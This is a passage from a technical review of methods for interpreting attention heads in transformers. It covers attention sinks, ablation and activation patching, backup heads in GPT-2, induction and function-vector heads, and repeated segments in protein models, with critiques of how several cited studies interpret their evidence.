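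Attention sinks probably have no single mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces a circuit of several components and notes that each one is missing from some other models that still have sinks. A head can also switch off without a sink if each position attends to itself. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) found that this pattern is common in trained transformers. Some sinks also carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) cites work on image models in which sink positions collect and redistribute information about the whole picture. Researchers should therefore check how much a sink contributes before discarding it from an analysis.

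In models that process both images and text, some image patches act as attention sinks. Earlier researchers had tried to move this "misplaced" attention to more relevant parts of the image. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that in the full-attention models it examined, removing an image sink moved its weight to the text sink instead. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same.

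### A test on business-process logs

In *Attention Please*, Käppel, Ackermann and colleagues (2024) took up this debate for models trained on event logs. They trained a small transformer, with one attention layer of four heads, to predict the next activity in a business process. Using eight real logs, including one from a help desk and one of sepsis cases, they asked whether the attention weights show that the model has "achieved an understanding" of the process. They concluded from two preliminary tests that the weights can serve as explanations, but neither test fully supports that conclusion.

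In the first test, which follows Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights, Käppel and colleagues compared normally trained models with models whose attention parameters they had frozen. They would have distrusted the weights if very different weights had given the same predictions, but on most logs this did not happen. However, they count the value and output matrices among the attention parameters, so freezing these parameters also restricts what the heads copy. This restriction could change the predictions even if where the heads attend made no difference.

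In the second test they hid one event at a time, once by replacing it with a blank in the input and once by setting its rows and columns to zero in every head's attention pattern. The two predictions were usually almost identical, so they concluded that individual attention values are relevant. But the test compares these two predictions with each other, not with the original prediction. Suppose the model gives "close ticket" a probability of 0.80, and hiding an event either way leaves it at 0.80. This counts as a success, although the event has no influence on the prediction. The test also treats events with large and small weights alike, so it cannot show that a larger weight means more influence.

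Käppel and colleagues later built two methods that turn attention into a graph of the process. They checked the graphs by masking activities and correlating each activity's importance for the model with its importance in the explanation. The average correlations were an encouraging 0.70 and 0.60. But both methods also use the model's predictions on altered inputs, so these results can't be attributed to attention alone, and the study didn't compare the methods with one that leaves attention out. The graphs were far from complete, with average F1 scores of 0.22 and 0.36 against the model's own predictions. They also changed little when the input changed a lot. Käppel and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had learned mainly the most frequent paths and made a standard prediction for unusual cases.

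Käppel and colleagues pooled all four heads, so their study does not show what each head learns. This is its main limitation for anyone who wants to label a head.

### What weights alone can support

An engineer who has only the press model's attention patterns can claim a correlation and choose which heads and entries to test first. The patterns also show that a later entry hidden by a causal mask contributes nothing through the head, and that an entry with a tiny weight contributes little unless its transformed vector is very long. In both cases, the information may still reach the prediction through another head or position.

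The engineer cannot conclude from the weights that the model predicted a fault because of the warning, or that the warning mattered more than the pressure reading. To measure how much each input matters, Bastings and Filippova recommend methods that follow the whole computation from input to output, such as multiplying each input by its gradient or deleting entries one at a time. These methods also have flaws. For example, deleting an entry may produce a log unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone.

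## Removing a head to test whether the model needs it

The most direct way to test whether a model needs a head is to ablate it, which means running the model without the head's contribution and measuring how much worse the predictions become. The result depends heavily on what replaces the head's output and how the experimenter measures the damage.

### The pruning experiments of 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the outputs of heads to zero in a trained English-French translation model. They measured translation quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. The part of the model that reads the source sentence has 96 self-attention heads. When they removed these heads one at a time, only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it.

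The other 88 heads may still contribute to the model's performance. Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that seemed least important. They could remove about 20 percent of the translation model's heads, and 40 percent of the heads in a BERT model, before performance dropped sharply. Many heads can be removed individually but not all together, so Michel and colleagues call such a head "redundant given the rest of the model".

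In the same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a learned gate to each of 48 encoder heads in an English-Russian model, then continued training with a penalty for every open gate. The model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 gates closed. The last heads removed were those with recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. Kadem and Zheng's review misreports this result, listing heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important. The encoder kept learning while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over work from the others. The experiment therefore shows how few heads a retrained encoder needs, not which heads the original encoder used.

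*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a similar surplus of heads in a theoretical model. The model, a simplified attention layer, needed only about one head for each hidden feature in its data, and the rest could be removed without much loss.

### What to put in the head's place

Let a(x) be the output of a head on input x. It can be split into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and δ(x) is how far its output on x departs from that average. Zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0 and removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces it with μ and removes only δ(x). Resample ablation replaces it with a(x′), the head's output on some other input x′.

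In the factory-press example, suppose the head adds 2.2 to the logit for a shutdown when the log contains an overheating warning and 1.8 when it does not. If half of the reference logs contain a warning, the head's average contribution is 2.0. The table shows the effect of each method when the log contains a warning.

| Method | Contribution after replacement | Change in the shutdown logit |
|---|---|---|
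| No ablation | 2.2 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2.2 |
| Mean ablation | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Resampling from a log without a warning | 1.8 | −0.4 |

Zero ablation makes the head look eleven times as important as mean ablation does. Most of the difference comes from a constant boost that the head gives on every log, with or without a warning. Later layers may rely on this constant, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to warnings. They may also never have received an output of exactly zero from the head in training. Zero ablation is still useful for testing whether the model can run without the head.

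Mean ablation removes only the information that varies between inputs, so its result depends on the reference set. If every reference log contained a warning, the average would still indicate a warning, and the test would miss the head's contribution. The average can also be a vector that the head never produces. Resampling avoids this by using a real output from another log, but that output also carries other information from that log, so the experimenter has to average the results over many draws.

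The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five heads in Llama-3.1-8B for their importance to school mathematics problems. Zeroing them lowered performance by 40.6 percent and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3 percent, a difference within the variation between samples of problems. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6 percent. However, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when a model is trained to reason, found that the versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore used zero ablation and interpreted large effects only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output.

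### Patching with a chosen input

Activation patching is a more targeted form of replacement, in which the experimenter chooses a second input that differs from the first in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If zeroing a head makes the model answer wrongly, the head might be handling the landmark, but it might also be handling English or the fact that the sentence asks for a place. Replacing the head's activity with its activity on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. If the prediction then moves towards "Paris", the head carries information about which landmark it is. Using an Italian version of the original prompt instead would test for information about language.

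Patching can go in two directions. Noising inserts activity from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and tests whether the model needs the original activity to keep its answer. Noising is resample ablation with a carefully chosen x′. Denoising inserts activity from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, and tests whether that activity is enough to restore the answer.

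Noising and denoising can give different results for the same head. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination of the two words. The altered prompt consists of two random words. Noising the head stops the model from answering "Prize", because the neuron no longer receives "Nobel". Denoising the head alone does not restore the answer, because the second word is still random, so a researcher who ran only the denoising test would overlook the head.

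The opposite happens when either of two heads can do a job alone. Noising one leaves the other working, so the model still answers correctly and neither head seems to matter. Denoising either one restores the correct answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations because it lets researchers control what changes and tends to keep the network's activity closer to normal. A patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre cannot identify a head that recognises landmarks in general, because both prompts mention a landmark.

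### A worked example: copying words in GPT-2

Huang shows that a simple ablation can go wrong in many ways. The model is GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and the task is to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt consists of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the right continuation is the fourth word. Huang generated 200 prompts and used half to choose the heads and half to test them.

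Code that removes a head should do so before the output projection, where each of GPT-2's 12 heads has its own slice of one long vector. After the projection, a slice of the same size contains contributions from all 12 heads, so removing it would affect all of them.

Suppose a layer has two heads, A and B, that produce 2 and 3, and the projection writes their sum and their difference (A − B) to the residual stream, giving 5 and −1. Removing head A correctly means setting its 2 to zero before the projection, which gives 3 and −3. Setting the first number to zero after the projection gives 0 and −1, which removes part of B's contribution and leaves part of A's.

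Huang found this error while auditing existing code. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the wrong and correct methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller, related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

With all its heads in place, GPT-2 chose the right word in 99.5 percent of the copying prompts and scored 0 percent on the control task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Accuracy can't drop below zero, so it can't show whether removing a head hurts addition. On copying, accuracy drops only if the damage is large enough to make another word more probable than the right one. If the probability of the right word drops from 0.60 to 0.35 and every other word stays below 0.35, accuracy is unchanged.

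Huang therefore used the log probability of the right answer, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A loss of 1 nat divides the probability by e, about 2.72, and a loss of 0.1 nats lowers it by roughly 10 percent. The drop from 0.60 to 0.35 is a loss of 0.54 nats.

Log probability also has weaknesses. It hardly changes once the model is nearly certain, and it cannot distinguish a head that favours the right name from one that favours names in general, so Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference between the right answer and a specific wrong one. But if a model strongly favours the wrong answer, an intervention that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement. They advise computing several measures and checking the two answers separately.

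**Comparing with other heads.** On the held-out copying prompts, removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which divides its probability by about 1.5. For random sets of five heads, the average drop was 0.029 nats, and none of 1,000 such sets had a drop as large as the selected heads did. Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where a removal can disturb all later layers. Huang therefore also drew comparison heads from the same layers as the selected heads. Their average drop was 0.051 nats, so the position of the selected heads does not explain the effect.

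The same five heads also mattered for addition, a task that doesn't involve repeating words. Their average effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger than their effect on addition, which implies a loss of about 0.273 nats on addition. About 8 percent of random sets showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and 27 percent of random sets showed one at least as large (p = 0.274). The effect on copying held up in the larger run, but the evidence that the heads matter specifically for copying became weaker.

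In DistilGPT2, by contrast, removing the selected heads raised the loss on copying by 0.586 nats, 0.492 more than on addition, and no random set of heads was as specific to copying. The procedure can therefore detect specificity. However, GPT-2 cannot add these numbers at all. A task it performs well would better test whether removing the heads spares its other abilities, but Huang tried no other control task. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the damage in both models may come from removing a constant that later layers rely on.

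### Focused attention without a measurable effect

A head's attention pattern does not predict the result of ablating it, though a striking pattern makes the head an obvious candidate. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that works on tables. It receives rows with known answers and predicts the answer for a new row. It has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between the columns of a row.

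In one test, each row contained three random numbers, a, b and c, and the answer was a · b + c. The researchers measured how concentrated each head's attention was using normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the weight falls on one position and 1 when it is spread evenly. In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 were equally focused, both scoring 0.22. Removing head 2 from that layer changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of removing either of the other two heads at any layer. Removing head 0 from the first layer had almost no effect.

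Entropy measures how narrowly a head attends, not where it attends or what it writes. Two equally focused heads can read different columns, and later layers may use only one head's output. A second test, in which the answer was the square of the sum of 50 numbers, showed the same contrast in the first layer.

In that test, the largest effect came from head 2 in layer 16, and the paper describes head 2's peak as moving from layer 0 to layer 16. This wording is misleading because each layer has its own heads with their own weights, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 16 are different heads with the same number. The evidence also comes from only two artificial datasets, and even the largest effects are small. It is enough to show that a head's focused attention doesn't imply that the model needs that head, but not to assign general roles to TabPFN's heads.

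The near-zero result for head 0 has another possible explanation. Something else in the network may have compensated for its removal.

### How GPT-2 finds the indirect object

The best-known example of such compensation comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other in 99.3 percent of cases. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

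Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. A second group, the S-inhibition heads, carries this signal to the end of the sentence and makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The number before the dot is the layer, and both numbers are counted from zero.

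The label "name mover" is based on both where the heads attend and what they output. The heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of sentences, because zero ablation had given noisy results. The averages came from sentences built on the same templates but with three unrelated names, such as Mary, John and Anna. Averages over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to identify the indirect object.

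They then removed all three name movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference dropped by only 5 percent.

### Backup heads

After the removal, other heads began to copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effects, which had contributed little before, and called them backup name movers. Four of them resemble the name movers in what they attend to and write, while the others behave in more varied ways. Two further heads normally lower the score of the right name. After the removal, one lowered it less and the other began to raise it. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, caused this compensation, but they did not test this.

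The name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, but someone who saw only the 5 percent result might conclude that they do nothing. Compensation can also be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on other models in which later components made up for about 70 percent of a lost contribution, leaving about 30 percent visible.

Patching one head at a time can also miss these heads. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to recover the circuit by restoring single heads after altering the second "John". In most versions of the test, they detected only one of the three name movers. Results also depended on how they altered the name. Replacing it with the other name kept the sentence normal. When they added random noise to its vector, head 0.10 appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps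 to detect the repeated name. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, so the test no longer measured its normal behaviour.

### Searching for backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a way to find backups systematically. They remove each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a set of primary heads, here the three name movers. The score is the difference between the two effects:

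score(u) = effect of removing u without the primary heads − effect of removing u from the intact model

Each effect measures how much the whole distribution of predicted tokens changes. If removing a backup head has an effect of 0.02 in the intact model and 0.30 once the name movers are gone, its score is the difference, 0.28. A head with an effect of 0.50 in both cases scores 0, as does a head that has no effect in either. Ordinary ablation would rank the backup far below the head with an effect of 0.50.

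Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backups among 141 candidate heads. Ordinary single-head ablation ranked them with an AUROC of 0.603, where chance is 0.5. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, and using the difference between the two measurements gave 0.941. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage at similar depths, the score fell to about 0.40. The method therefore depends on which heads are removed, and disturbing the model in general does not reveal the backups.

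They also tested whether the backups sustain the behaviour. In their version of the task, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they then held the backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups could not respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because it shows that the change in the backups offsets part of the loss.

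The AUROC of 0.941 is weaker evidence than it appears. Only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-ranked heads, though random selection would find fewer than one on average. A much simpler score, which measures how closely the size of a head's output varies with that of the name movers, reached 0.93 without removing any heads. Using mean instead of zero ablation raised the AUROC of single-head removal from 0.603 to 0.753 and that of the new method from 0.941 to 0.974, so part of the original gap between the two methods reflects a weakness of zero ablation.

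The method also requires knowing the primary heads in advance. Researchers can use it to look for substitutes for the name movers, but not to establish that an arbitrary head is idle when removing it has no effect. The score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests on several mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

Even a well-studied circuit may have more substitutes than anyone has found. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified reproduce 87 percent of the full model's logit difference on their own. But when the researchers searched for combinations of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56, so something outside the circuit was evidently able to keep the model working.

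### Checklist for a removal experiment

Anyone who claims that a model needs a head, or that it does not, should be able to answer these questions:

- Does the code remove the head's result before the output projection and leave the other heads' results unchanged? Does switching the ablation off restore the original predictions exactly?
- What replaced the head's output, and which inputs supplied the average or the substitute? Does the effect persist with another kind of replacement?
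- In a patching experiment, what differs between the two prompts, and did the researcher test both directions?
- Can the measure register partial damage, or is the model already near 0 or 100 percent accuracy?
- Did the researcher choose the heads on one set of examples and test them on another?
- How large is the effect of random heads from the same layers?
- How much does the same removal damage other tasks that the model performs well?
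- If the removal had no effect, did the researcher look for heads that became important afterwards and remove those too?

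## Tracing what a head reads and writes

An ablation can show that a model needs a head without showing what the head does. Huang's five heads in GPT-2 mattered for copying repeated words, but the experiment did not show what information they used or what they passed on. A mechanistic account has to explain both. The best-understood account is that of the induction head.

### An induction head, step by step

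Suppose a log reads "alarm, reset, start, alarm". "Reset" followed the first "alarm", so an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "reset" next. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

1. At each position, the previous-token head attends to the position before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of "reset" now also contains the information that "alarm" preceded it.
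2. At the last "alarm", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its keys come from the information about predecessors, so the query matches the position that "alarm" preceded.
3. The value at that position contains the token "reset" itself, and the output projection turns it into a higher logit for "reset".

The table shows these steps with invented scores.

| Position | Token | Predecessor written by the earlier head | Score for the last "alarm" | Attention weight |
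|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | none | 0 | under 0.01 |
| 2 | reset | alarm | 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | start | reset | 0 | under 0.01 |
| 4 | alarm | start | 0 | under 0.01 |

One layer is not enough for this. A head computes each score from the states at two positions, and in the first layer the state at position 2 contains only "reset", so the score can't depend on the "alarm" before it. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. The later head copies "reset", which plays no part in the matching.

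A plot of the induction head's attention would show "alarm" attending to "reset" but not why. A plot of the previous-token head would show only each token attending to the one before it, and the head's role becomes clear only from what the induction head reads. The same steps work for any two tokens, so the pair does more than store which tokens usually follow which.

### Checking the account in small models

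Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. They tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where the usual statistics of language don't help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence of the current token.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights without running the model. Multiplying a head's value and output matrices with the model's embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers every token's logit. In a copying head, each token should mainly raise its own logit. They summarised the table by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. They did the same for the matching step, which compares the current token with the token before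 each position. All the induction heads were near the positive extreme on both measures.

Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head. A strong connection could have had either sign, so the positive eigenvalues are evidence beyond the strength of the connection. They do not consider eigenvalues a perfect test for copying.

The induction circuit has at least two heads but can include more. After publication, the team found a bug that had affected their diagram of the connections between heads. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

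Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the simple account with causal scrubbing, which replaces activity inside the network with activity from other inputs that should make no difference if the account is right. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the test, which used another two-layer model without MLPs. According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a reader's notes on the work, the simple account explained 35 percent of the model's performance. A refined version, in which the heads can match on three consecutive tokens, explained 86 percent.

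Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous "alarm" and copies its position number, and the induction head then attends to the next position. In larger models, induction heads may also depend on "context matching" heads, from which a probe could read which hidden pattern the sequence was following. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing these heads made the induction heads attend less accurately, and that it damaged the models' predictions much more than removing equally many other heads did.

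### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the attended token's logit (copying). They proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

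In 34 models, they found that this ability appears abruptly. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference in loss rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change occurred in one-layer models. This evidence is correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible.

To intervene, they let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

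kⱼ′ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. The keys then contain information about the predecessor without an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models also made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier. In separate ablations of small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared when they removed the induction heads.

They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The table gives their own grading of the evidence.

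| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They think the most plausible alternative is that larger models form other combinations of heads in the same window, and that these combinations contribute more.

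In eight small models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. Removing the top head significantly reduced copying in three of them, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Backup heads could explain this. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head.

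### Heads that carry a summary of the task

In-context learning can also mean learning a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model should continue with "slow". Copying can't produce this answer, because "slow" does not occur in the prompt.

Researchers have found that some heads write a summary of the task, called a function vector. When the outputs of these heads are averaged over many antonym prompts and the result is added to a prompt without examples, the model tends to give antonyms. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

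To score a head, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They defined function-vector heads as the top 2 percent of heads on this score, and induction heads as the top 2 percent on prefix matching. In seven models, the two groups had no heads in common. But the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so an ablation of one type could easily include heads that partly perform the other type's function.

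Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by mean ablation and measured accuracy on example-based tasks they had not used to score the heads. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. But in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads when the top function-vector heads were spared. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably.

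Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, so this result does not refute their findings. Induction heads mattered more for that difference than function-vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. "Drives in-context learning" is therefore too vague a label for either type of head.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) provides evidence on the other side. Removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32 percent, to near chance, and eliminated most of the benefit of examples on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such results come from heads that do both jobs, but they did not test these two models.

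In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first had high induction scores that declined later in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model but excluded from the training loss any token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7 percent of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued random repeated sequences correctly 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for a normally trained model. A model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random scored 93.5 percent.

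At the end of training, the model still averaged 19.5 percent on 34 tasks that require more than copying, compared with 20.6 percent for the normal model. When the examples never contained the right answer, it scored 22.1 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for the normal model. It had also still developed function-vector heads. Strong induction heads therefore do not seem necessary for learning such tasks, though the accuracies are low and some prefix matching remained.

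Some of the remaining heads also attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to instead of raising it. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the altered model did this, compared with two of the ten in the normal model.

### What the summary depends on

The split between reading and writing also helps explain how function vectors form. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the vector for a prompt is approximately a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples. When some examples in a prompt fit more than one task, the heads gave more weight to the examples that identified the task. For instance, "sheep: sheep" fits both forming plurals and copying, while "dog: dogs" fits only forming plurals.

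To find the cause, they patched queries, keys and values separately. The preference disappeared when they gave the ambiguous examples keys from clear ones, so the preference depends on the keys. Letting examples draw on earlier examples made the function vectors more effective. The queries and keys contributed to this gain more consistently than the values did.

A function vector also needs later heads that can turn the rule it supplies into an answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a test of this in Gemma 2-2B, using a rule under which the third item repeats the first. Adding the vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 percent. With nine later retrieval heads removed, accuracy reached only 13 percent.

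### Writers and cancellers

Heads that respond to the task don't all support the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. One rule, for example, labels a pair A if its numbers add up to more than 7. The rules came from two families, giving six combinations of model and family.

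Wang selected heads whose direct effect on the answer depended on the labels in the examples, and other heads with large direct effects. For each head, Wang compared prompts with the same question but different rules and measured how far the head's direct contribution moved the answer towards the right label. Heads that moved it at least 5 percent of the way are "writers", and heads that moved it at least 5 percent in the wrong direction are "cancellers". The standard procedure for finding function-vector heads is different and may select different heads.

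On 500 new prompts per combination, zeroing the writers lowered the log probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 to 0.99 nats, and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.13 to 0.29 nats. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, the two effects were −0.25 and +0.29, and zeroing both groups together had no effect on average. An experimenter who only zeroed both groups together could have concluded that none of these 14 heads mattered.

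Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the intact models were right only 54.6 to 60.8 percent of the time on a choice between two labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about how cancellers affect a model that can do its task well.

**Splitting the output by source.** To find what a canceller responds to, Wang split its output into the parts that come from each position in the prompt. The part from position j is

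contributionⱼ = αⱼ (u · Wᵒvⱼ)

As in the earlier log example, position j's contribution is its attention weight αⱼ times a contribution per unit of weight, uᵀWᵒvⱼ. Here vⱼ is the value vector at position j, Wᵒ is the head's output projection, and u is the direction that favours the right label over the wrong one. The contributions from all positions add up to the head's direct effect on the choice between the two labels.

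In an invented example, a head puts a weight of 0.2 on a comma, 0.6 on an example label and 0.2 on the question. Per unit of weight, their values contribute 0.1, −0.5 and 0.1. The head's total effect is 0.02 − 0.30 + 0.02 = −0.26, and all of the suppression comes from the label.

Wang then kept the weights fixed and shuffled the values among the positions. Swapping the comma's value with the label's changes the total to 0.06 − 0.10 + 0.02 = −0.02. Averaged over all possible orders, the total is −0.10, so shuffling removes 62 percent of the suppression. If every value had contributed −0.26 per unit of weight, shuffling would have changed nothing. The test therefore measures how much the effect depends on which value receives which weight.

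For the strongest canceller in each combination, shuffling removed 52 to 83 percent of the suppression. Compared with writers, cancellers attended less to the example labels and more to the commas and spaces between items. Yet for 20 of the 27 cancellers (counting a head once for each family of rules), most of the effect came from the examples and the question. In the smallest model, the strongest canceller's suppression came almost entirely from the labels.

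The test shows that these heads depend on content, but not which property of the content makes them suppress the answer. It also measures only their direct effect on the output, not their effect through later components. Heads labelled "cancellers" do not always suppress the answer. When Wang removed one group of them on an antonym task, the logit of the right answer fell by 1.56, so the group supported the right answer on that task.

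### Repeated segments in proteins

Induction heads also occur in protein models. Pomerants and colleagues had ESM-3 fill in a hidden amino acid in natural proteins that contain two copies of a segment. The model was correct 99.0 percent of the time when the copies were identical and 79.0 percent of the time when mutations had replaced some of the amino acids in one copy.

The smallest set of heads and MLP blocks found to preserve at least 85 percent of the model's performance contained about 14 percent of the components for identical copies and 17 percent for approximate ones. The set for approximate copies also worked on identical ones, but the set for identical copies did not fully work on approximate ones. The model therefore seems to use one general mechanism, with additional parts for inexact matches.

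The match-and-copy step carries over from language models. In the middle layers, induction heads attend from the hidden amino acid to its counterpart in the other copy and are the first heads to promote the right answer. As in text, they depend on earlier components, and the input has little direct influence on them. (In a related model, ESM-C, the direct influence is larger.)

A text model can prepare for this step by searching for the current token, but here the current amino acid is hidden, so the model has to align the two copies by their surroundings. Heads that attend at fixed distances and neurons in the MLP blocks help with this. Some of these neurons respond to one amino acid, others to groups that often replace each other in evolution. The latter matter most in early layers and could help the model match segments that are similar but not identical. In the last layers, MLP neurons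 make most of the adjustments to the prediction, with a smaller contribution from heads that favour particular amino acids.

The evidence for the individual steps is less direct than for the two-layer text model. Pomerants and colleagues used an approximation to patching to estimate the importance of components, and they labelled each neuron by the property it correlated with most strongly. They call the resulting sequence of steps plausible.

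The account fits the model's failures. Accuracy was only 45 percent on copies of at most ten amino acids, of which 25 to 50 percent differed, compared with 96 percent on copies longer than 25. Separately, Pomerants and colleagues gradually mutated one of two identical copies and tracked the estimated contribution of the induction heads. The contribution dropped sharply once 30 to 40 percent of a copy ten amino acids long had changed, but for a copy 30 amino acids long, it dropped only after 75 to 80 percent had changed. Accuracy was 42.9 percent when mutations had inserted or deleted amino acids. Such mutations shift the distances between matching positions, which could disrupt the fixed-distance heads, but the study left these cases out of its circuit analysis.

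## Testing a head's label beyond the task that suggested it

A functional label usually comes from a narrow set of examples, but people read it as a general description of the head, so it also predicts what the head will do on data nobody has checked. Suppose the press head is strongly active at 200 positions in a random sample of ordinary logs. The label "attends to overheating warnings" predicts strong activity at 100 positions, and the head is strongly active at 90 of them. The label's precision is 90 / 100, or 90 percent. Its recall is 90 / 200, or 45 percent, which means it misses more than half of the positions where the head is strongly active.

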